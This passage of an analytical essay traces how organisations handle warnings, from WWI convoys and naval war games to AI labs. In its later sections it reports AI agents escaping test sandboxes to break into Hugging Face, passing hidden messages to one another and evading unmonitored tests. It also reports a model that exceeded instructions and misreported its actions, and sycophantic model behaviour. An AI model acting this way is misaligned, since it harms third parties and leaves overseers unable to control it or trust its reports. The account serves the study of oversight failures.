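The argument that a convoy is a bigger target was also wrong, because a submarine has to find ships before it can attack them. If a submarine's crew can see a ship 10 miles away, a ship sailing alone is visible across a strip of sea 20 miles wide. Twenty ships on separate routes are visible across strips totalling 400 miles, but the same ships in a convoy two miles wide are visible across only 22. A submarine would therefore meet the convoy about one-eighteenth as often as it would meet the separate ships. When it does, it may have time to hit only one or two before the escorts respond.

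In April the Allies and neutral countries lost about 880,000 tons of merchant shipping, and about one in four of the ocean-going ships that left Britain did not return. On 26 April Rear Admiral Alexander Duff, Henderson's superior, recommended convoys for ocean trade, and Admiral John Jellicoe, the professional head of the Navy, approved them the next day. A trial convoy left Gibraltar on 10 May and reached Britain without loss. Monthly losses fell to about 350,000 tons in September and 290,000 in November.

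Convoys cannot account for all of this fall, because losses had already dropped by about a third in May, when very few ocean-going ships sailed in convoy. The loss rates for the rest of the war are better evidence. Submarines sank fewer than 1 per cent of the ships in ocean convoys and several times that share of the ships sailing alone.

David Lloyd George, the Prime Minister, later claimed that he had forced the Admiralty to act. The War Cabinet agreed on 25 April that he should visit the Admiralty, and Duff wrote his recommendation the next day. The admirals had made their decision before Lloyd George arrived on 30 April. Duff and Jellicoe denied that the coming visit had influenced them, and the naval historian Arthur Marder largely accepted their account. The dates fit either account. The April losses were alarming enough to change the admirals' minds without Lloyd George's intervention,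 and the United States had entered the war on 6 April, so the Admiralty could expect more destroyers. Sims, by now an admiral, was also in London arguing for convoys.

Posen's theory fits these events fairly well. Henderson was a maverick who passed his figures to Lloyd George's circle outside the normal chain of command. But Maurice Hankey, the War Cabinet's secretary, had failed to persuade Jellicoe and Duff of the case for convoys in February, even with the Prime Minister present, so civilian pressure was not enough on its own. Culture helps to explain the resistance, since many officers thought escorting merchant ships was too defensive and wanted to hunt submarines instead. Rosen's promotion routes explain little, because the change took only weeks. By April, unlike in February, the admirals had a better count, results from the coal trade and much worse losses.

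The Admiralty's caution about escorts was reasonable as long as the count seemed sound. But by March it had the early results from the coal convoys and could have run a trial ocean convoy with a handful of warships. Its few weeks' delay after that looks like hardening, although it gave way much faster than the Bureau of Ordnance did over the magnetic exploder.

### War games that changed minds about carriers

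The US Navy changed its ideas about aircraft carriers between the wars, although no crisis forced it to. It tested new ideas in war games with model ships at the Naval War College in Newport, and in 21 large exercises at sea, called Fleet Problems, between 1923 and 1940. At the college, which Admiral William Sims ran after the First World War, players used imaginary carriers before the Navy had a real one.

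War games at the US Naval War College suggested that a carrier's strength depended on how many aircraft it could launch at once. Captain Joseph Reeves, who had taught tactics at the college, took command of the battle fleet's aircraft in 1925 and tried the idea on the Navy's first carrier, the Langley. He had the crew launch and land aircraft much faster, and raised the number aboard from about a dozen to around 40.

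In the Fleet Problem of January 1929, Reeves took the new carrier Saratoga away from the main fleet with a single cruiser and sent about 70 aircraft to attack the Panama Canal at dawn. The umpires ruled that the aircraft had wrecked some of the locks and that the defenders had then sunk the Saratoga. The result gave some support to both sides of the debate. Reeves's supporters concluded that a carrier could strike a major target on its own, while the fleet's commander-in-chief still thought that battleships would decide a war. Later exercises suggested that carriers were very vulnerable once an enemy found them, so more officers came to think that carriers should strike first and operate away from the battleships.

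Several features of the exercises made it hard to dismiss an unwelcome result. The two sides were free to surprise each other, and umpires decided who had won each encounter. Many officers met afterwards to criticise what had happened, so a commander could not easily hide an embarrassing defeat. The Navy also held another exercise the next year and could test a disputed result again under different conditions, whereas the organisers of Millennium Challenge could not let the fleet stay sunk.

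People also moved between the college, the fleet and the offices that bought aircraft. Officers at Newport could correct the rules of their war games using measurements taken at sea, so an unrealistic rule was less likely to stay in use for years.

The Navy had unusual advantages. A 1922 treaty stopped it from building battleships but let it turn two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers Lexington and Saratoga, so it could experiment with carriers without giving up new battleships. In 1926 Congress required aviators to command carriers, which created the kind of career path that Rosen describes. The Royal Navy also held exercises with carriers, but the Royal Air Force controlled their aircraft for most of the period and British naval aviation fell behind, so good exercises alone were probably not enough.

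The Navy also came to overestimate the danger to submarines because of the exercises. Aircraft and sonar appeared to find them easily, and commanders criticised captains whose boats were detected. Many captains learned to attack cautiously from deep water, relying on sound. Nobody was dropping real depth charges, so the exercises could not show that the danger was smaller. Free play and open criticism do little to correct a mistake that both sides share. After the war began, the Navy replaced many of these captains with bolder ones.

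### Confidential reports and independent investigators

The aviation industry has tried to make learning from crews' reports routine. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

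The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, then invited pilots to report their mistakes, but they were reluctant to confess to an agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the FAA had NASA collect the reports instead, and NASA removes the names. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. Pilots, controllers and others have since sent in more than two million reports.

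The system clearly gets people to disclose evidence they might otherwise keep to themselves. Its effect on safety is harder to measure, because aircraft, training and cockpit warning systems improved over the same years. Analysts also cannot use the reports to calculate how often a problem occurs, since nobody knows how many people stayed silent. A rise in reports can even be a good sign. In a 1996 study of hospital units, Amy Edmondson found more recorded drug errors in the better-led ones, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them.

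Confidential reporting would have helped less in Boisjoly's case, because his managers already had his warning and gave it too little weight. An independent investigator handles that problem better, because the person judging the evidence is not defending their own earlier decisions.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air accidents but does not build aircraft or write the rules for flying them. In 1994 a Boeing 737 rolled over and crashed near Pittsburgh, killing 132 people. Boeing argued that the pilots might have caused the crash by misusing the rudder. This was possible, but the investigators, who had failed to explain a similar crash in Colorado three years earlier, kept testing the valve that moved the rudder. In 1996 they made a valve jam by chilling it and feeding it hot fluid. A Boeing engineer studying the data then realised that a jammed valve could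 send the rudder the opposite way from the pilot's command. The board concluded in 1999 that this had probably happened, and the Federal Aviation Administration later ordered a new design.

However, the board can only make recommendations. After a fuel tank exploded on a TWA airliner in 1996, it urged the FAA to reduce the flammable vapour in such tanks, but the FAA did not require this until 2008. Independence is also easy to lose. NASA reorganised its safety offices after Challenger, but the Columbia accident investigators found that the offices still depended on the Shuttle programme for money.

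### Assigned critics and sincere ones

An easier remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group whatever they personally believe. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that this works as well as real disagreement. In experiments published in 2001, she and her colleagues found that people in groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas than people in groups where someone argued the same case on instruction. This was true even when the group knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the assigned position. In a related experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for what they already believed. They may have felt that they had considered the other side.

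These were short exercises with little at stake, and they measured people's thinking more than whether their decisions were right. Other evidence is more favourable to devil's advocates. In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people usually made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they relied on an expert's plan alone. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues reported in 2002 that real disagreement did more than assigned criticism to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their first choice.

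A devil's advocate is worth having when nobody disagrees, but leaders should first find out whether somebody already does. Sincere dissenters usually know which facts trouble them and have a reason to keep pressing, though they risk their careers. They still need a test of their case that their opponents cannot control. Van Riper did not have one in Millennium Challenge, where the controllers decided whether his attack had worked.

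## Releasing AI systems first and correcting them later

OpenAI's doctrine of iterative deployment rests on the belief that correcting systems in use makes AI safer than long preparation in the laboratory would. The company tries its models on real customers, whose complaints are harder to overrule than Van Riper's attack on a simulated fleet, because the people running that game could refloat the ships.

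### OpenAI's argument

The company's case has three premises:

1. Laboratory tests miss much of what people will do with a system.
2. Weak systems fail in small ways, and their failures teach the company how to make stronger ones safe.
3. Society adapts better to a series of steps than to one jump.

OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". The public finds misuses that testers did not imagine. OpenAI still saw a need for testing, and had spent more than six months making its GPT-4 model safer before releasing it. It also offered its most capable models only through its own services, where it could watch for misuse and change the system. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall them. The case for correcting mistakes later therefore applies mainly to models that the developer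 still controls.

The argument about small failures appears in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023. The company defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It thought that releasing less powerful versions and learning from them would help it avoid having only "one shot to get it right". It also thought planning without experience was hard because most expert predictions had been wrong so far. This approach can work only if the early failures are small enough to recover from and the lessons still apply to the next system.

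OpenAI also argued that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand AI and regulate it while the stakes were fairly low. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* explains that this view is attractive because people prepare better for powerful AI when they have actual systems to think about.

All three premises are more convincing if AI improves steadily. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, and now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If a leap were coming, the only useful practice would be to treat today's systems with much more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI gave the example of GPT-2, which it at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. If progress is continuous, the company wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

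Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. OpenAI had released the model in stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version, and Brundage thinks this was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi quoted a version of the company's statement that described the earlier approach more harshly, as caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems.

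The disagreement affects how the company treats employees who ask for more time. If the GPT-2 release was iterative deployment, the doctrine allows months between steps and a request for delay is consistent with it, but if the release was excessively cautious, the same request repeats an old mistake. Brundage also objected that the post seemed to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company would slow down.

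### What could count against the doctrine

Iterative deployment is the doctrine that a company learns from releasing its AI systems. A release that goes well seems to support the doctrine, and so can one that goes badly, because the company has learned something from it. If OpenAI records every failure as learning, its releases test the doctrine no better than a scripted exercise would.

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans if the balance shifted between the benefits of releases and their harms, such as helping malicious people or speeding up an unsafe race. But it named no level of harm that would trigger the change, so its leaders can always say that the balance has not shifted yet.

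Each premise is easier to test on its own:

| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Laboratory tests miss real uses | Many failures after release are ones that a cheap test would have caught |
| Small failures teach | The same kind of failure returns after the fix, or a failure does harm that nobody can undo |
| Steps give society time | Models improve faster than people and governments can respond |

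The premise that society will have enough time to respond is most obviously in doubt. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because AI agents now handled much of that work. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, so AI was not yet improving itself unaided.

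Faster research need not make progress discontinuous, but it makes two of the premises harder to satisfy together. Suppose a company's models improve in a year as much as they used to in two. The company can release twice as often to keep each step the same size, but people have half as long to adjust. If it keeps its old timetable instead, each step is twice as large and lessons from one model are less likely to apply to the next. OpenAI expected in 2023 that the final stages of the transition would probably go quickly, even if it started slowly, so by its own forecast it will learn least from releases about the next system when mistakes matter most.

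### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, describes how this happened. The account is unusually candid, although it comes from the organisation that made the mistake.

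OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, its engineers train the model on examples of good answers, then score answers the model writes using several reward signals and adjust it to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's use of memory and the freshness of its data.

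Each change had looked beneficial when the engineers tested it alone. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably made the model even more sycophantic.

The update then went through four kinds of review:

| Review | What it was for | Result |
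|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scoring the model on set questions in maths, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Spot checks | Having experienced staff talk to the model, to catch what other tests miss | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Looking for direct harm by malicious users, and for bad answers on subjects like suicide and health | No problem that OpenAI reported |
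| A/B test | Comparing the old and new versions with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new one |

None of these reviews measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company was also researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not yet made this work part of its launch reviews. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

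A few people had a bad feeling about the update, but its scores were good, and the managers chose to launch it. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

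### Whether the testers deserved more weight

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and said its testers had been "hinting at something important". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as the company's post, the software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated tests and user trials.

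The user trial was poor evidence on the question the testers had raised. A sycophantic model tends to please users, so they are at least as likely to prefer it as to prefer a sound one. The trial also counted thumbs-up ratings, which the engineers had just trained the model to earn. Newport's torpedo engineers made a similar mistake when they used a recorder that measured pressure to check a depth gear that also measured pressure.

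Suppose the managers had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the update had a serious fault of character, and that testers would be uneasy about 60 per cent of faulty updates and 20 per cent of sound ones. The testers' unease was then three times as likely if the update was faulty, and should have raised the chance to 25 per cent. If users would like a faulty update as much as a sound one, the good trial should not have changed that figure. But managers who believed that users would like 90 per cent of sound updates and only 30 per cent of faulty ones would have lowered it to 10 per cent again, cancelling out the testers' doubts on the strength of a trial that contained no information about them.

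The belief at issue is the working rule that good scores and user approval outweigh the impressions of expert testers, which is narrower than iterative deployment. The rule was testable, members of the company had evidence against applying it to this update, and those in charge received that evidence. It is harder to establish whether they gave it too little weight, because OpenAI did not report how often its testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If testers object to every launch, their objection to this one is very weak evidence.

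The managers probably gave the testers' concerns too little weight, even given what they knew at the time. OpenAI employed the testers to catch what scores and trials might miss, but then relied on the scores and trials to decide whether to release the update. It also knew that it had added a new signal from users and that none of its reviews measured sycophancy. Nothing required the update to go out that week, so the company could easily have spent a few days questioning the testers and writing a test for sycophancy. OpenAI's account does not mention anyone asking for this, so it gives no evidence that the managers refused.

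The rule therefore hardened only mildly and briefly. Correcting the mistake within days shows that the managers were not attached to the result, though it does not change how they weighed the evidence beforehand. The Bureau of Ordnance, by contrast, took well over a year to give up its magnetic exploder.

OpenAI also promised to change the rule and block launches over issues such as deception, unreliability or problems with a model's personality, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It would give spot checks more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before its launch. It would also announce small updates and their known limitations, which it had not done properly in April because it expected users to notice little difference.

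The case gives mixed support to iterative deployment. Real use exposed the fault in about two days, as the doctrine predicts. But a test for sycophancy could have exposed it earlier, and the company already had researchers working on related problems. The episode shows that customers find faults that laboratory tests miss, but it is much weaker evidence that such tests could not have found them.

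### Robinson's case for nuclear standards

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing its models' most dangerous abilities. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. On 3 October 2026 he explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without the care he thought necessary.

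Robinson's main objection was to iterative deployment, which he said "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He also argued that current tests cannot guarantee that a model will behave safely after release. If so, running the same tests for longer will not be enough. Robinson called for new science as well as borrowed expertise.

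The claim about periodic failures depends on how quickly the company learns. Suppose each launch has a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure. The chance of at least one over 12 launches is then 46 per cent, and it approaches certainty as launches continue. If the lessons from each launch cut the risk of the next by a tenth, the chance over 12 launches falls to 31 per cent, and even an endless series has only about a 40 per cent chance of a serious failure. But each new model is also more capable, and if this raises the risk as fast as the lessons lower it, Robinson is right that another failure is only a matter of time.

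Periodic failures are tolerable if they can be reversed quickly, like the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI could withdraw in a day. Robinson was concerned about failures that nobody can reverse. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his argument that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any nuclear meltdown, yet AI companies use far less redundancy than the nuclear industry.

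His comparison also has a weakness, since airlines and nuclear operators became safe partly by trial and error, learning many of their precautions from accidents. OpenAI cites the same industries as a model for its layered safeguards. The main difference is that a regulator has to approve an airliner before it carries passengers, and a manufacturer cannot skip that approval by promising to fix problems later.

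Not all the incidents Robinson cited concern iterative deployment. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during an evaluation, and in a later incident a model got past restrictions on its internet access during training. Neither happened because OpenAI had released a model to the public too early. They support his wider complaint about haste, but they also weaken the assumption that a model is harmless until its release, since a company that delays a launch may still have an accident before it.

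An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The spokesperson denied Robinson's conclusion but did not address his argument that a method that depends on finding faults in use must keep producing faults.

It is not clear how much of this Robinson had told his superiors. Tom's Hardware reports that he felt he should have stayed and fought for change, but thought it next to impossible because everything moved so fast. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his remark that the company "has thrived by trial and error". If he is right, the company may be in a competency trap, practised at launching quickly but not at the slower method he preferred.

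### The model that OpenAI held back

The best evidence against Robinson came a few days before his essay. On 28 September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to release in October. The company had designed the model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's safety team found that the model sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

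GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make a model persistent without also making it exceed its instructions. Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision to cancel the launch a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

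The decision is good evidence that OpenAI does not simply release everything and correct it later, because leaders who had stopped listening to their own staff would be unlikely to give up a launch planned for the following month. It is only one decision, though, and the company made it during a summer of public scrutiny. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI has learned the lesson of April 2025, when the scores were good but the testers were uneasy. In September 2026 the evaluations were bad, so the leaders could hold the model back without trusting anyone's impressions over the scores. Their promise to block a launch on qualitative evidence alone would be properly tested only if the scores were good again.

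OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, confirmed that the company had held the model back. It also said that OpenAI now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and that this was slowing its releases. The company had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, which answers Brundage's objection, at least on paper. They also bring OpenAI somewhat closer to the industries Robinson admires, where safety cases are common.

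OpenAI had announced two days earlier that staff from four outside organisations would assess its safety work from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and they will have access to some unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's evaluations of its models' behaviour, such as its lack of a test for sycophancy in 2025.

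The assessors may have more trouble finding out what employees think. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that they would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

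These limits matter because the warning about GPT-4o came from testers, not from evaluation scores. An assessor who saw only the evaluation data from April 2025 would have thought the update was good, while one who could talk to the testers might have heard that it felt wrong.

California sued OpenAI in the same week. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of having a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety, and counted 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. These are allegations, but the lawsuit may bring out internal documents that show what OpenAI's leaders knew before particular decisions.

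### Google's refusal to release a chatbot

Google had held back a model for much longer. Two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, worked on Meena, a chatbot that Google described in a January 2020 research paper and later developed into LaMDA. They wanted to release it to the public. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that executives had rejected several of their requests, including one to give outside researchers access, because the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters.

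Google's caution was reasonable given what its leaders knew. Chatbots of that period readily made up facts, and a company whose business depended on answering people's questions had a lot to lose. The engineers could show that people enjoyed talking to their chatbot, but the GPT-4o update later showed that enjoyment is weak evidence of safety. Refusing a limited trial with outside researchers was less reasonable, because it could have produced evidence about the chatbot's safety at little risk.

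Google abandoned the doctrine soon after a competitor ignored it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and less than ten weeks later Google announced Bard, a public chatbot based on LaMDA. Google's engineers almost certainly had not solved the problem of invented facts in that time. Either the old standard had been stricter than necessary, or Google lowered it under commercial pressure. The episode also counts against the idea that releasing AI in steps gives society more time. ChatGPT may have been a small step for OpenAI, which already had similar models in use, but it pushed Google, its largest rival, to move faster.

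In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the company's chatbots. Google had rehired both founders two months earlier and licensed their company's technology. Other families brought similar cases. In November 2025 Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle several of the cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

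If the families were right, no later correction could repair these failures, which is inconsistent with the second premise of iterative deployment. The failures are weaker evidence that Google was right about LaMDA, because Character.AI chose to offer emotionally engaging characters to teenagers, and a more restricted chatbot might have done much less harm. Google's refusal also did not keep the technology from the public, because the people who knew how to build it left for a start-up.

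In August 2022 Google took a middle course between releasing LaMDA and withholding it, and began letting small groups of people use it in a few restricted demonstrations through an app called AI Test Kitchen. By then De Freitas and Shazeer had been gone for most of a year, and Character.AI was about to open its own chatbot to the public.

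## Warnings and safety assumptions inside AI labs

A company that holds a model back from the public still has to test it, and the tests can cause accidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents weaker safeguards than its public products have because it assumed the test environment was isolated. Some of its staff had seen signs since late May that the environment was not isolated.

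### Why the tests had fewer safeguards

Developers test a model's hacking ability in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment where the model can attack targets without harming anything outside it. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it turned off the filters that normally stop a model from attempting an attack. With the filters on, a test would measure the filters as well as the model.

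This is a good reason to turn off safeguards that change a model's behaviour, but not safeguards that only observe it. OpenAI had a safeguard of the second kind, a monitor that checks the reasoning a model writes down as it works and alerts staff to anything dangerous. The company used such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version of the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had since used lessons from the incident to improve how well its monitoring spots this kind of behaviour.

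The assumption of isolation is also weakest during hacking tests, when developers need it most, because a sandbox is software and these tests measure how well a model can break software. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before relying on it, but a sandbox that holds one model may not hold a more capable one.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, give some idea of how often a sandbox may need to contain a model. The institute deliberately gave models internet access in 122 runs, and in 10 of them the models took unauthorised actions, according to *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of that year's incidents. At that rate, a developer has about an 82 per cent chance of at least one such run in every 20. The rate would differ elsewhere, since one model was responsible for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and some runs had faulty instructions. Still, a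 developer that routinely tests such models should expect them to try to go beyond their task.

Very hard tasks seem to have made this more likely at OpenAI. The test that led to the breach had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

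### What staff saw before the breach

OpenAI published its account on 26 August. It gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What it mainly shows |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Failure to pass information on |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Possible hardening |
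| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut it down and began repairs | A sound response to part of the evidence |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the hacking tests | Failure to pass information on, and possible hardening |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again, and OpenAI did not notice | Lack of monitoring |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Lack of monitoring |
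| 19–21 July | An alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it told Hugging Face and then the public | A quick response once staff understood the evidence |

OpenAI has not said whether the team told anyone in late May, or whom it told. If a manager heard the warning and dismissed it, the case would look more like hardening. But the company writes that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, so the information had not reached their own leaders after more than a week.

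Of these events, the decision of 27 June is the closest to hardening. An alert during a hacking test is weak evidence that something is wrong, because the agents are supposed to be hacking. But the responders had found that agents were using an internal service to communicate and move around the network, which should not happen in an isolated test. This was strong evidence against the assumption, and stopping one test would presumably have caused only a delay.

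It is harder to judge whether the on-call staff weighed that evidence unfairly, because OpenAI has not published their reasons. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, complains that the report includes no employee's reasoning. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, so the staff may also have been unsure of their authority.

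The July repairs rested on an auxiliary explanation, that the sandbox was sound apart from the faults the responders had found. This was a reasonable guess, and it implied that the repaired sandbox would hold. The sandbox failed within about a day, but OpenAI did not find out until 19 July. It could easily have checked by running its existing monitor on the resumed tests. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected.

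OpenAI judged its own response differently in two documents published on the same day. In the technical report it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter post that they "should have". The first wording is compatible with reasonable caution, but in the second OpenAI concedes that somebody ought to have acted.

The company also now expects responders to pause the activity when one of the most severe alerts arrives, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, the on-call staff apparently thought the test should continue unless they had a reason to stop it.

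Hugging Face made a common security mistake when it failed to escalate a warning. Its security system linked the first signs of the attack but did not rate the alert as serious enough to call the on-duty team.

### The emails about monitoring

The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the breach to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the story, which DT Next republished, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

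This is the best evidence of deadline pressure in the affair. It also nearly meets the conditions for hardening, because the executives received the warning and, by this account, responded by citing the schedule. A launch date may be a reason to accept a risk, but it is not evidence of how large the risk is. OpenAI already had a monitor it could have extended to the tests. This would have used computing power, but the employees were asking for much less than a new safety system.

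It is less clear what evidence the employees had. The published extracts describe a worry about monitoring, not an observation that agents had escaped, and the emails may have been written before anyone had seen an escape. If so, the executives refused a precaution that could also have shown whether agents were escaping, but they did not yet have a bad result to explain away.

The story also relies partly on unnamed employees, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its reporters saw the messages themselves. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company takes any security concern seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. The story does not report that he denied the exchange.

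Outsiders described a similar reception. In July researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths to show the company's weaknesses. His first response, like the Bureau of Ordnance's response to Sims, was about the people who brought the finding rather than the finding itself. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

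### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic, a main rival of OpenAI, made the same assumption about its own tests. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had reached real systems during hacking exercises, and a later review found a fourth. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, a partner company had built the exercises, and the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Each model ran for between about 10 and 34 hours without the safeguards of Anthropic's products.

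The four incidents show an unchecked assumption and weak detection, since Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of them. Nothing in the account suggests that an employee had warned about the exercises or that a deadline had rushed the exercises, so the incidents are not a case of hardening or of a warning that failed to reach the right people. Google and Meta have disclosed similar escapes from test environments, so the assumption seems to have been common in the industry.

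Anthropic's explanation of the incidents is a better test of how it treats evidence. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment, meaning how reliably the models act as their developers intend. One reason it gave was that the models had written that they were in a simulation. This auxiliary explanation was convenient because it blamed the set-up rather than the models.

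Anthropic then tested its explanation that the set-up was to blame. When researchers repeated the exercise, the model responsible for the most serious incident acted harmfully in about 80 per cent of runs, and newer models did so in about 30 per cent. This difference suggests that the set-up alone was not to blame, since it should have affected the models in much the same way. In another experiment, the first model admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic took about six weeks to revise the explanation, which had suited the company, and by 9 September had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing that they were in a simulation.

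### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

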